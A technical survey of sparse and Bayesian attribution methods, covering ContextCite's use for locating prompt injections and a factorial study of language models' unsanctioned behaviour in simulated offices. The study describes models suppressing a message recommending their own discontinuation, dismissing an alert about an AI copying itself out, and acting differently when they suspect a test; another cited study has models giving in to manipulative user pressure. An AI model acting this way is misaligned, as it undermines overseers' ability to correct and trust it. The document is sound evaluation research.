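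Other variants combine sparse and Bayesian methods differently. According to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), G-LIME fits a Bayesian linear regression with a modified elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties. It then ranks the parts of the input by how they enter the surrogate as the lasso penalty changes. KL-LIME (Peltola, 2018) explains Bayesian models. It treats the complex model as the reference model and projects its predictions near one input onto a simpler surrogate, much as projection predictive selection does for regressions. This carries the uncertainty in the complex model's predictions over to the explanation.

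### Finding the sentences behind a statement

When a language model answers a question from a long document, a reader may want to know which sentences led to a particular claim. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, call finding these sentences context attribution. It differs from ordinary citation, which identifies text that supports the claim. For example, a sentence that the model misread can cause a claim that nothing in the document supports.

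ContextCite divides the context into d sources, usually sentences, and works as follows:

1. Draw a random ablation vector of d zeros and ones, in which each source has a probability of 1/2 of being kept.
2. Delete the sources marked 0 and compute the probability p that the model would now write exactly the same statement.
3. Convert p to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better.
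4. After n such ablations, fit a lasso with the log-odds as the outcome and the ablation vectors as the factors.

The scores are the effects that the lasso estimates. A score of 3 means that keeping the sentence multiplies the odds of the statement by about 20. The method never generates a new answer, so it has no sampling noise, but it needs the probabilities that the model assigns to a fixed text. Unlike LIME, it weights every ablation equally, so the surrogate describes the model's behaviour over all subsets of the context.

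To check that sparsity is a reasonable assumption here, Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B summarise news articles and answer questions about Wikipedia articles, with 1,000 examples of each task. They deleted each sentence of the context in turn and called it relevant if deleting it changed the probability of the model's statement by a factor of at least two. The number of relevant sentences was often small, even in long contexts. The lasso also predicted the effects of new ablations accurately after a few runs, whereas least squares needed many more. In one example with a context of 98 sentences, 32 ablations were enough, and two of the sentences accounted for most of the statement's probability.

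The lasso's success on new ablations is stronger evidence for sparsity than the count of relevant sentences. The count excludes a sentence that changes the probability by a factor of 1.5, although twenty such sentences could together matter more than one that it includes. It also misses repeated information, because deleting only one of two sentences that state the same fact may change nothing.

Theory helps explain why so few ablations can be enough. If only k of the d sources matter and the ablations are independent, the lasso needs a number of ablations proportional to k · log d. That number therefore grows by about half when the context goes from 100 to 1,000 sentences, and doubles when twice as many sentences matter.

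Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. They deleted the highest-scoring sources and measured how much the log-probability of the statement fell. They also computed the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities over random ablations. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. It also beat a lasso with KernelSHAP's weights, especially with few ablations. This would be expected if that weighting wastes runs on nearly full and nearly empty contexts.

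When single words served as the sources, ContextCite's predictions correlated less with the actual probabilities, though it still did at least as well as the alternatives. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many individual words, or that words depend on one another too strongly for a linear surrogate to capture. The first explanation would mean that sparsity depends on how finely the researcher divides the input.

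ContextCite can be used to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the model's answer. In tests with handwritten and automatically optimised attacks, it gave the injected text the highest score more than 95% of the time, though some of the test sets had only about 20 examples. In one exception, the model refused to summarise an article about a lake in New York State, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model still refused after Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the injection, so ContextCite had found the actual cause.

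The scores can be misleading when statements depend on one another. Suppose a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The first statement stays in place during the ablations, and the second follows from it, so the document's sentence giving his birth year may get no credit for his age. Deleting a sentence can also change what a later "he" refers to. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few ablations to check the surrogate's predictions before trusting its scores.

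### Learning from attention instead

ContextCite needs at least 32 extra runs of the model for every response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reduces this computation with a method called AT2. It uses attention weights, which determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. A transformer model has many attention heads, each with its own weights. Averaging the weights across heads gives good attributions for some models and poor ones for others. AT2 learns a coefficient for each head and scores a source by adding up the attention it receives from all heads, weighted by these coefficients.

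The coefficients still come from ablations. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry used 2,000 training examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, AT2 scores a new response in less than half the time of a single run. Including training, AT2 takes less compute than running 32 ablations per response after about 2,000 responses, and less than running 256 per response after about 250.

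AT2 was about as accurate as a separate surrogate that used many ablations per response, even for a model where average attention did badly. Its accuracy was similar when it was trained on a general collection of instructions instead of examples from the task at hand. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to remove irrelevant passages before the model answered a question, AT2's scores improved the answers more than those from a surrogate with 32 ablations.

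AT2 assumes that the same attention heads are informative for every response, instead of assuming that few sources matter. This makes it better for scoring thousands of responses from one model. For investigating one unusual response closely, a surrogate fitted separately to that response is better, because the researcher can add ablations until the scores settle and test the surrogate on that response. AT2 also gives no measure of uncertainty.

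### Training examples as factors

ContextCite's regression builds directly on datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. In a datamodel, the candidate factors are the training examples, and each run trains a new model on a random subset of them. The outcome is that model's output on one test input. A lasso then estimates how much each training example contributed to the output. The main design difference is that each datamodel run leaves out a fixed share of the examples, whereas ContextCite includes or excludes each source independently.

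Retraining makes datamodels require far more compute than ContextCite, especially with tens of thousands of candidates. Later methods avoid most of this retraining. TRAK (2023) estimates each example's influence from the gradients of a few trained models, and MAGIC (2025) differentiates through the training process itself. Neither fits a sparse regression, but researchers still judge such methods by how well they predict the results of retraining on random subsets.

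### What a horseshoe prior would change

ContextCite and datamodels use the lasso, so a researcher could replace it with a horseshoe prior without changing the rest of the procedure. The figures below are calculations from the results in earlier sections, not experimental findings.

Suppose a context has 100 sentences, the researcher runs 256 ablations, and the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. Each score then has a standard error of 2/√256 = 0.125, and the detection threshold for 100 candidates is 0.38. A lasso that removes noise reliably has to subtract about three standard errors, or 0.375, from each score. It reduces a score of 1 to about 0.63 and a score of 5 to about 4.6. The horseshoe would reduce the same scores by only about 0.03 and 0.006. A researcher who expects three influential sentences would set τ₀ to 3/97 × 0.125, or about 0.004.

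The lower bias would matter most for estimating how large an effect is. It would matter less for finding the most influential sentences, because the lasso largely preserves the order of the large scores. A test that deletes the three highest-scoring sentences might therefore show little difference between the two methods.

The credible intervals could be more useful. A lasso score of zero can mean no influence or too few ablations, whereas a posterior that extends from zero to a large value would show that the influence is still uncertain. However, horseshoe intervals often miss effects just below the detection threshold. They would also describe only the uncertainty about the linear surrogate, so she would still need to test the surrogate on new ablations.

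With 32 ablations and 100 sentences, these calculations no longer apply. There are fewer runs than factors, and chance alone usually produces at least one pair of sentences whose presence is correlated at 0.6 or more. The posterior may then have several peaks, each assigning the effect to a different sentence. The lasso would typically report one set of scores with no sign of this ambiguity. A horseshoe posterior could show it, but only if the sampler visits all the peaks.

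The horseshoe should add only a modest amount of computing time. For a problem of this size, Makalic and Schmidt's sampler would draw a few thousand samples in seconds, which is often less time than it takes to run a large model dozens of times on a long document. But ContextCite reuses its ablations for every statement in a response, while the horseshoe would need a new fit for each one. For a response with 20 statements, the sampling could take a minute or more, whereas the lasso is almost instantaneous.

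### When parts act together

A linear surrogate gives each part a single score, which can hide how the parts combine. Suppose two sentences both contain the answer to a question, and the log-odds of the correct answer rise by L if the context includes at least one of them. Keeping the first sentence raises the log-odds by L when the second is absent, but has no effect when the second is present. With random ablations, each sentence has an average effect of L/2.

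Now suppose each sentence contains half of the answer, so the model needs both. Keeping the first raises the log-odds by L if the second is present and has no effect otherwise. The average effect is again L/2. The scores are therefore identical in the two cases, even though deleting one sentence does no harm in the earlier case and removes the whole effect in this one. The linear surrogate explains two-thirds of the variance in both cases.

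An interaction term, the product of the two factors, distinguishes these cases. Its coefficient is −L if the sentences are interchangeable and +L if the model needs both. The model often needs both when a question combines several documents. In one of ContextCite's examples, the question was which artist had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. A passage about the album and a passage about the artist's collaborations scored highest, but the scores alone don't show whether the model needed both.

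Adding interactions greatly increases the number of candidates, since a context of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Including the pairs raises the detection threshold from 3.03 to 4.13 standard errors. The standard error is also twice as large for a pair as for a single sentence, because the product of two centred factors has a variance of 1/16. In the example with 256 ablations, an interaction has to reach about 1.03 in log-odds to be detected, compared with 0.38 for a single sentence in the surrogate without interactions. Detecting an interaction of 0.38 would take more than seven times as many ablations.

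A prior can reduce this burden if it uses the structure of the problem. *BaGGLS* (2025) proposes a global-local shrinkage prior for yes-or-no outcomes that groups terms by the interactions they belong to, so related terms can be shrunk or kept together instead of treating thousands of pairs separately. It was designed for biology, where the factors might be short DNA patterns that affect a gene only in combination. In the paper's simulations, BaGGLS detected interactions better than competing methods such as the lasso and ran many times faster than sampling under a horseshoe prior. The speed comes from a variational approximation, so its uncertainty estimates need checking. The simulations also don't show how well the prior would work on ablations of a language model's context.

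*SPEX* (2025) is a non-Bayesian method that has been tested directly on language models. It represents the output as a sum of products of the factors and assumes that only a few of these products have large coefficients. It chooses the ablations so that an algorithm from error-correcting codes can find those products without listing every combination. This lets it handle about 1,000 inputs, whereas earlier methods for interactions were limited to about 20. On long inputs, it reconstructed the model's outputs up to 20% more accurately than methods that score each part separately. However, it needs tens of thousands of runs, while ContextCite can work with 32.

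*ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold by using a regularity in how language models combine their inputs. When a group of parts has a strong joint effect, its smaller subsets usually have effects too. The method fits decision trees to the outputs and extracts the important interactions from the trees. The same regularity would support a shrinkage prior that penalizes a pair's interaction less when its members have large individual effects. Such a prior would fail when two sentences each reverse the answer and together cancel out. Each sentence's effect averages to zero over random ablations, so only the interaction term shows that they matter.

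## Finding which features of an environment change a model's behaviour

The attribution methods above explain one output by removing parts of its input. To learn what makes a model misbehave in general, a researcher can instead vary the model's situation, such as whether someone plans to replace it or whether a person will review its work. In a factorial design, she sets several such factors independently of one another in each run and estimates all their effects from the same runs. As with random removals, the factors are then correlated only by chance.

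The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a large study of this kind, *Propensity Inference*, in April 2026. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran 23 language models a total of 628,653 times in 11 simulated environments, most of them office settings. Each environment gave the model an opportunity for unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that violate norms or human intentions. In one, a model sorting a chief executive's messages could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the model. In another, a model reviewing security alerts could dismiss a report that an AI had tried to copy itself out of the company's systems. The language model GPT-5 judged whether each run contained the behaviour.

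The study varied 12 factors. Six were strategic, meaning that they changed how much a goal-directed model would gain or risk by misbehaving.

| Factor | Type | Values | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Strategic | 2 | Whether the system prompt gives the model a goal |
| Goal conflict | Strategic | 2 | Whether the humans' aims conflict with the model's |
| Threat | Strategic | 3 | Replacement, another threat or none |
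| Action oversight | Strategic | 2 | Whether people will review the model's actions |
| Action efficacy | Strategic | 2 | Whether the unsanctioned act would achieve its purpose |
| Reasoning privacy | Strategic | 8 | Who can supposedly read the model's reasoning |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | Non-strategic | 5 | How firmly the prompt forbids unwanted actions |
| Independence instruction | Non-strategic | 5 | Whether to act alone or consult humans |
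| Reasoning instruction | Non-strategic | 6 | How to think about the task |
| Filler richness | Non-strategic | 2 | How much irrelevant content there is |
| Date | Non-strategic | 8 | When the scenario takes place |
| Reasoning tag | Non-strategic | 8 | The label the model puts around its reasoning |

Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression in which every value of every factor has its own effect:

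log-odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + c₁₂(x₁₂)

Here xⱼ is the value of factor j in a run, and cⱼ(xⱼ) is the effect of that value. The 12 factors have 53 values in total, so there are 53 effects. When a regression covered several models and environments, each model-environment pair had its own intercept b, but all pairs shared the same effects.

### What the study found

The largest effects came from goal instructions, goal conflict, instructions against misaligned behaviour and instructions about acting independently. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a goal instruction or a goal conflict changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5 (about 0.4 in log-odds). When either factor clearly affected one model in one environment, the effect was in the expected direction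 92% of the time.

Action efficacy had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by the consequences of their actions. They add that their scenarios often described goal conflicts over several paragraphs but mentioned efficacy more subtly, so the models may not have noticed it.

To compare the two types of factor, the study measured how much each improved the log-likelihood, a score for how well the regression fits the outcomes. Let A be the improvement over a model with intercepts alone when only the strategic factors are included, B the improvement with only the non-strategic factors, and C the improvement with all 12. The strategic share is

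(A − B + C) / 2C

This is the Shapley value from KernelSHAP, with two groups of factors in place of the parts of an input. If A is 60, B is 50 and C is 100, the share is 55%. For most of the 17 models with enough data, the share was between 30% and 70%, and the average was slightly above half. The exact split means little, because a different choice of factors would have changed it. The measure also doesn't account for the number of effects in each group, which was 19 for the strategic factors and 34 for the others. Järviniemi and colleagues estimate that correcting for this would raise the strategic share slightly.

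In its summary, the UK AI Security Institute argues that these results support the view that earlier examples of unsanctioned behaviour partly reflect genuine misalignment. But in the paper, Järviniemi and colleagues write that their work gives no direct evidence on such deeper questions, because they did not explicitly model what the language models believed or wanted. Their caution seems right, since a goal conflict can change behaviour by making an option more noticeable or a request look suspicious.

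### How well the regression fits

A regression can rank the factors correctly and still describe behaviour badly. To check how well the regression describes behaviour, Järviniemi and colleagues ran a random subset of configurations 30 times each for a few pairs of model and environment. The same configuration can produce different behaviour each time, and the repeats measure how much of the variation is due to this chance. The rest is the explainable entropy, the uncertainty that a perfect formula based on the configuration would remove.

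On average, the regression captured about half of the explainable entropy, but only when it included factors specific to each environment and a separate effect for each of the eight goals. The 12 standard factors alone often captured much less. These estimates are rough, and one exceeded 100%. Some of the unexplained half may come from interactions between factors, which the regression leaves out. In one environment, some of it comes from the random seed that chose which transcripts the model had to review, because neither version of the regression included the seed.

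The way Järviniemi and colleagues developed the environments could also bias the results. Models typically never misbehaved in the first versions, so the researchers changed the environments until the models did. If a researcher makes such changes while the model faces a threat, misbehaviour will probably be rarer once she removes the threat, even if the threat has no effect. This is because she selected changes that worked with the threat present. To limit this bias, they tested each change on random configurations and random models. Some bias may remain, because the configurations expected to cause misbehaviour were also the most common. For example, 75% of runs had a goal conflict.

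The models also at times expressed some suspicion that they were being tested. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of the transcripts checked, and in 69% of those from one environment. Järviniemi and colleagues considered estimating how such suspicion changes behaviour, but their data contained little evidence on this question. The effects for the Claude 4.5 models may therefore partly describe how they act when they suspect a test.

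The study used HiBayES, the institute's software for Bayesian analysis of AI evaluations. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) advise checking that R-hat is close to 1 for every parameter. In some of the study's regressions, the four chains did not all converge, and Järviniemi and colleagues discarded the chains with a lower log-likelihood than the best one. This probably did little harm, because a logistic regression with normal priors has a posterior with a single peak, so the discarded chains had not reached a second peak. A horseshoe posterior can have several important peaks, and discarding chains could then hide a competing explanation.

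### When the lack of a sparse prior matters

The study gave each of the 53 effects an independent Normal(0, 1) prior, which doesn't assume sparsity. Kaplan (2024) uses this distribution to illustrate the ridge prior in *Bayesian Variable Selection and Sparsity*. For a factor with two values, the difference between their effects has a prior standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so a fourfold change in the odds is unremarkable under this prior for every factor.

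With pooled data, the choice of prior hardly matters. The study divided the models into four groups by capability, and the most capable group had 112,733 runs. The number of positive cases in each environment implies a standard error in this group of about 0.03 in log-odds for goal conflict, and about 0.05 for an instruction that appeared in only 5% of runs. These figures ignore the weights that the study used to make each model count equally, which would raise them somewhat. A prior with a standard deviation of 1 shrinks such estimates by well under 1%. The detection threshold for 53 candidates is 2.8 standard errors, or between 0.08 and 0.15, and the main effects are far above it.

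A sparse prior could still change the conclusions about small effects. Järviniemi and colleagues found that one reasoning tag, SCRATCHPAD_REASONING, had a small effect on the most capable models. Researchers had already suspected that models recognise this tag from published safety tests, which makes the effect more credible than if the tag had been picked out afterwards. But the evidence is weak. Eight tags and four groups of models give 32 estimates, so about 1.6 of the 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance, and only a couple did. A horseshoe prior would probably shrink the effect almost to zero.

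The prior matters more when the researcher studies one model in one environment. Of the study's 253 model-environment pairs, 74 had no positive cases and another 24 had fewer than ten. GPT-5 misbehaved in only one of the 11 environments. With no positive cases, the researcher can tell that the behaviour is rare but can learn almost nothing about its causes, so the posterior for each effect is nearly the same as the prior. A ridge prior then gives wide intervals, whereas a horseshoe prior gives narrow ones around zero. The narrow intervals would look like evidence that no factor matters, although they come from the prior.

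With only a few positive cases, both priors have drawbacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 dismissed the self-copying alert in 6 of 1,767 runs. Even if goal conflict had no effect, all six cases would fall in the conflict runs about 18% of the time. The standard error for goal conflict is about 0.94, and the ridge prior shrinks the estimate by about 31%. The remaining noise typically multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.9, so a ranking of the 53 effects would be mostly noise. A horseshoe prior would remove nearly all of this noise, but it would also remove any real effect that multiplies the odds by less than about 14.

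Testing many values separately adds to the problem. One of the study's charts shows how often each factor had at least one clear effect across the 253 pairs, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that they did not adjust it for the number of values. A factor with eight values allows 28 pairwise comparisons. Even if the factor has no effect, at least one of these would look significant about half the time when data are plentiful. The chart is therefore a poor guide to whether the date or the reasoning tag matters, though it is a fair guide to the direction of effects.

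### Near-separation in the GPU environment

In the GPU procurement environment, a company has decided to buy a type of AI chip, and a manager asks the model to email a colleague objecting to the purchase. Failing to send the email counts as unsanctioned. The three Claude 4.5 models almost never failed to send it when there was no goal conflict. Goal conflict therefore comes close to separating the two outcomes, and full separation would make the maximum-likelihood estimate of its effect infinite.

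Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to send the email in 1,326 of its 2,498 runs. If all these failures occurred in the 75% of runs with a goal conflict, the failure rate was 71% with a conflict and zero in the roughly 625 runs without one. We could then conclude only that the effect is probably at least 6 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of failure by about 400. If we ignore the other factors, the study's priors would give an estimate of about 6. Under an unregularized horseshoe, the posterior median would be about 15 and the mean would not exist. A regularized horseshoe with the Student-t slab described earlier would give a median of about 9. These estimates differ because of the priors, so the researcher should report that the effect is very large without giving a precise value.

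The effect is also hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models often asked the manager to clarify the request before sending anything. That may be a sensible response to a tense situation, even though the manager was busy and the decision was urgent. The models voiced suspicion of a test in only 6% to 19% of the transcripts checked here, so suspicion is not an obvious explanation.

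The GPU environment strongly influenced the pooled results. Järviniemi and colleagues had found some evidence that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict. They then repeated the analysis without the four environments, including the GPU one, in which it was most debatable whether the behaviour was wrong. The effects of goal instructions and goal conflict became much smaller in the two most capable groups, and they attribute the change mainly to the GPU environment. The apparent trend may therefore be due more to that environment than to capability.

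### Letting effects differ between models

The regression behind that trend assumed that goal conflict has the same effect on every model in a group and in every environment. Other results from the study also contradict this assumption. More filler content increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and barely changed it in Google's.

Differences between models can cancel out in an average. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) describes an experiment in which models judged the behaviour of people in moral stories. The regression gave each model its own intercept but assumed that each factor had the same effect on every model. The estimated effect of the story's language was near zero, because some models judged more harshly when the story was in Chinese and others more leniently. A sparse prior on the shared effect would have removed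 this factor, even though it changed many individual verdicts.

Partial pooling avoids this by giving each model its own effect and assuming that these effects vary around a common average. If a model's own estimate has standard error e and the effects vary between models with standard deviation s, the estimate gets a weight of s²/(s² + e²) and the average gets the rest. With s = 0.5, Claude Haiku 4.5's estimate for goal conflict in the self-copying environment would get a weight of 22%. For a model with no positive cases, the estimated effect would come almost entirely from the average, so it would be a reasonable guess rather than a finding from that model's own runs.

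HiBayES was designed for this kind of analysis. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it especially when each evaluation has fewer than about 20 data points, as can happen with expensive agent tasks. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. In an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's.

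Järviniemi and colleagues describe a version in which each model has an underlying sensitivity to each factor, and its sensitivity in a particular environment varies around that value. They consider this more principled than their own method, but decided it would need many more environments to produce narrow posteriors. Having too few environments is also a reason to distrust the small standard errors of the pooled regression. Thousands more runs in the GPU environment would give a more precise estimate of the effect there, but wouldn't show whether that effect is typical of other environments.

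### A smaller study with interactions

In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) used a smaller factorial design to study how manipulative prompts affect the accuracy of answers. The system prompt told the model to put either truth or the user's satisfaction first. The user's message could contain any combination of four kinds of pressure: orders, insults, approval that depends on obedience, and a demand to accept the user's version of reality. This gives 2 × 2⁴ = 32 combinations. They tested six models on multiple-choice questions and recorded whether each model answered correctly. In a version where the user suggested a wrong answer, they also recorded whether the model accepted it.

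They fitted a separate logistic regression for each model and outcome, with five main effects and the four interactions between the system prompt and the kinds of pressure. They used no shrinkage prior. With only nine candidates, the detection threshold is 2.1 standard errors, barely above the usual 1.96, so a sparse prior would have changed little.

The same factor can affect models very differently. Orders multiplied GPT-5's odds of giving in by about 6.7 but nearly halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The demand to accept the user's reality multiplied GPT-5's odds by more than 100.

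For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same demand appeared to have almost no effect on average, but its effect depended strongly on the system prompt. The reported coefficients imply that the demand multiplied the odds of giving in by about 3.6 when the system prompt prioritised truth and by about 0.4 when it prioritised satisfaction. A researcher who looked only at main effects would have dismissed this factor.

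Järviniemi and colleagues tested few interactions. They checked whether action efficacy matters more when the model has a goal, when nobody reviews its actions or when it gets certain reasoning instructions, and found no significant interactions. They didn't test more because they expected interactions to be smaller than main effects, harder to estimate and likely to average out across models. The last two reasons are sound, but the first doesn't always hold, because An and colleagues' result for Gemini shows that an interaction can be much larger than the main effect.

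### A sparse model for interactions

The main study's 53 values form 1,251 pairs of values from different factors. Testing each pair separately at the 5% level would produce about 63 false positives if no interactions existed. A sparse prior is useful here because there are many pairs and most, such as a particular date with a particular reasoning tag, are unlikely to matter.

No published study appears to have fitted a horseshoe or spike-and-slab prior to the behaviour of a language model. In the closest work, by Skinner and colleagues, a language model supplies the prior, but the outcomes come from elsewhere. Other Bayesian work on evaluations addresses different problems. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, consider tests with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an output is harmful. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence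 in LLM Benchmarks*, group similar prompts so that near-duplicates do not count as independent evidence. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Statistical Models*, a guide to HiBayES, the built-in regression with interactions has no partial pooling, but users can add their own models.

The following model is an illustration of what a user could add. It covers one environment in which all 12 factors vary. For a run of language model m, let l be the value of factor j and r the value of factor k:

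log-odds = bₘ + Σⱼ αₘⱼ(l) + Σⱼ﹤ₖ γₘⱼₖ(l, r)

The main effects α are partially pooled across models, with no assumption of sparsity:

αₘⱼ(l) ~ Normal(ᾱⱼ(l), sⱼ²)

ᾱⱼ(l) ~ Normal(0, 1) and sⱼ ~ half-Normal(0, 0.5²)

The interactions γ are partially pooled too, but their average has a regularized horseshoe prior:

γₘⱼₖ(l, r) ~ Normal(γ̄ⱼₖ(l, r), ω²v)

γ̄ⱼₖ(l, r) ~ Normal(0, v)

v = c²h² / (c² + h²), where h = τ · ηⱼₖ · λⱼₖ(l, r)

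Each pair of values has its own v. The global scale τ, the local scale λ and the slab width c have the same roles as before. Each of the 66 pairs of factors, such as goal conflict and threat, has a new scale ηⱼₖ, which all combinations of the two factors' values share. If several of these combinations show an effect, ηⱼₖ grows and the model shrinks the pair's other combinations less, which is similar to the grouping in BaGGLS. η and λ have half-Cauchy priors with scale 1, and ω could have a half-normal prior with scale 1.

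Because v also controls how much an interaction can vary between models, the interaction for a pair with no effect stays close to zero in every model. If an interaction is positive in some models and negative in others, v can be large even though the average is near zero. The prior therefore keeps these reversals, which would average out if all models shared one effect.

If the researcher guessed that ten interactions were real, and a typical standard error were 0.1, τ would get a half-Cauchy prior with scale 10/1,241 × 0.1, or about 0.0008. The formula does not account for the group scales, so the researcher should simulate from the prior to check how many real interactions it implies.

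Judging by the study's counts, such a model would estimate the interaction between goal conflict and action efficacy with a standard error of about 0.07, using all 23 models in the environment with the most runs. With 1,251 candidates, the detection threshold is 3.8 standard errors, or about 0.25 in log-odds. For Claude Opus 4.5 alone, the threshold would be about 1.8 in log-odds, so only an interaction that multiplies the odds by six or more would stand out. Partial pooling helps detect smaller interactions in a single model only if the models resemble one another.

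Fitting this regression could be slow because it has about 30,000 coefficients for the 23 models, and the study's simpler regressions already took about a thousand hours of processor time in total. The coefficients are also partly redundant, since only 734 of the 1,251 interactions can vary independently once the main effects are included. A researcher could start with interactions that all models share and add differences between models only for pairs of factors that seem to matter, but this would miss interactions that reverse between models and cancel out in the shared estimate. If many small interactions explain the missing half of the entropy, the horseshoe would also remove them, so a researcher would need to check for this with the tests for dense effects described later.

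New runs are the best check on any interaction found with the statistical model, and a follow-up can need far fewer runs than the original study. The study included some instructions in only 5% of runs, so any two of them appeared together in about one run in 400. A follow-up that used the four combinations (both instructions, either one alone, or neither) equally often would reach the same precision with about 1/28 as many runs, if the behaviour were equally common in all four.

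## Shrinkage priors on network weights and internal features

The candidate factors so far have been parts of a model's input or settings of its environment, but shrinkage priors also apply inside a network. A researcher can put such a prior on a network's weights so that training removes inputs and units the network doesn't need. To study an existing model, the researcher can instead record its internal features and regress an outcome on them.

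### Automatic relevance determination

Each hidden unit of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. One input feeds many hidden units, so its influence depends on a group of weights.

Automatic relevance determination, which David MacKay and Radford Neal developed in the 1990s, gives each input j its own standard deviation uⱼ. All the weights that leave the input have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and that standard deviation. A common version sets each uⱼ to the value that makes the data most probable. If that value is zero, the weights are all zero and the input has no effect on the network's output.

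Linear regression is the simplest case, with one weight per input. For uncorrelated factors, an estimate β̂ with standard error e has variance u² + e² after averaging over the prior. The best value of u² is therefore β̂² − e², or zero if this is negative. When u² is positive, the posterior mean is β̂ − e²/β̂; otherwise it is zero. In the invented case of 400 runs and 100 factors, an estimate of 0.5 becomes 0.495 and an estimate of 0.1 becomes 0.075. Like the horseshoe, the method barely changes large effects, but it removes a factor only if the estimate is within one standard error of zero. About 30 of the 95 inert factors would therefore keep a nonzero effect, which the horseshoe's global scale prevents.

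### A horseshoe for whole units

In 2017, two groups independently put horseshoe priors on groups of network weights. If wⱼₖ is the weight from input j to hidden unit k, one version of the prior is

wⱼₖ ~ Normal(0, τ²λₖ²), with λₖ ~ half-Cauchy(0, 1)

All weights that enter unit k share the local scale λₖ. When λₖ shrinks to zero, these weights do too, and a ReLU unit without a constant term then outputs zero for every input.

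Sharing a scale also pools evidence. A single estimate two standard errors from zero is only 2.24 times as probable under a prior variance of three squared standard errors as under a variance of zero. If a unit has 16 such weights with independent errors, the ratio is 2.24 to the power 16, or about 400,000. The prior can therefore keep a group of weights that it would have removed if each had its own scale. However, one large weight also reduces the shrinkage of noise in the rest of its group.

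Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017), in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, used group priors to remove whole units from a network, which leaves a smaller ordinary network. Earlier methods could remove up to 99.5% of the individual weights in common networks, but the scattered zeros they left needed special storage formats. Louizos and colleagues also used the posterior to choose how many bits to store for each weight, since a weight with a wide posterior needs less precision. They reported the best compression rates at the time and credited both steps.

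*Model Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks via Horseshoe Priors* (2017), by Ghosh and Doshi-Velez, aimed instead to choose the number of hidden units. A Bayesian neural network with too many units makes very uncertain predictions, because a small data set cannot determine all the weights. In *Structured Variational Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks with Horseshoe Priors* (2018), Ghosh, Yao and Doshi-Velez improved this method by switching to the regularized horseshoe, because units that escaped shrinkage could have such large weights that small changes in the data altered the predictions. They also changed the variational approximation to model weights and scales jointly, because treating them as independent loses the link that lets a unit's weights and its scale approach zero together. The resulting networks were consistently more compact and predicted about as well. An extended version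 followed in 2019.

Neither result identifies which factors influence the output. Hidden units are interchangeable, so another training run could divide the same computation differently among them. Each input represents the same variable in every run, and the prior can select among inputs if it groups the weights leaving each one, as automatic relevance determination does.

Researchers have since tried the horseshoe in other kinds of network. *Shrinkage prior for implicit generative models* (Sinha Roy, Robert and Dutta, 2026) gives every weight of a generative network its own local scale. *Horseshoe Mixtures-of-Experts (HS-MoE)* (Polson and Sokolov, 2026) proposes using the prior to shrink the routing weights in models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks.

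### Dividing a variance budget

A shared scale treats all the weights of a unit alike. Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, let the weights compete instead:

wⱼₖ ~ Normal(0, τ²λₖ²ξⱼₖ), where ξ₁ₖ + ξ₂ₖ + … = 1

The product τ²λₖ² is the total variance for unit k's weights, and a Dirichlet distribution divides it among them at random, in shares ξⱼₖ. With a small concentration parameter, a few weights receive most of the variance. Arnstad and colleagues tested two versions, one with half-Cauchy scales, called the Dirichlet horseshoe, and one with lighter-tailed Student-t scales. They compared both with a Gaussian prior and the regularized horseshoe, using networks with 16 hidden units.

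On simulated data with ten inputs, five of which mattered, the prior had a large effect only when data were scarce. With 100 observations and uncorrelated inputs, the typical prediction error was 2.60 for the Gaussian prior, 2.36 for the Dirichlet horseshoe, 2.08 for the regularized horseshoe and 1.89 for the Dirichlet Student-t. With 500 observations, all four errors were between 1.10 and 1.15, close to the noise level of 1. In a test on breast cancer diagnosis, models with the three sparse priors classified 110 of 114 cases correctly and the model with the Gaussian prior 107, a difference too small to mean much.

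The priors differed more when Arnstad and colleagues deleted the smallest weights. In networks that predicted the age of abalone, a shellfish, those with the Dirichlet horseshoe prior stayed accurate until about 90% of the weights were gone, while the error of the Gaussian and regularized horseshoe networks began to rise at 40–50%. In their formulation, the regularized horseshoe has only one scale per unit, which may explain why they could delete so few weights from its surviving units.

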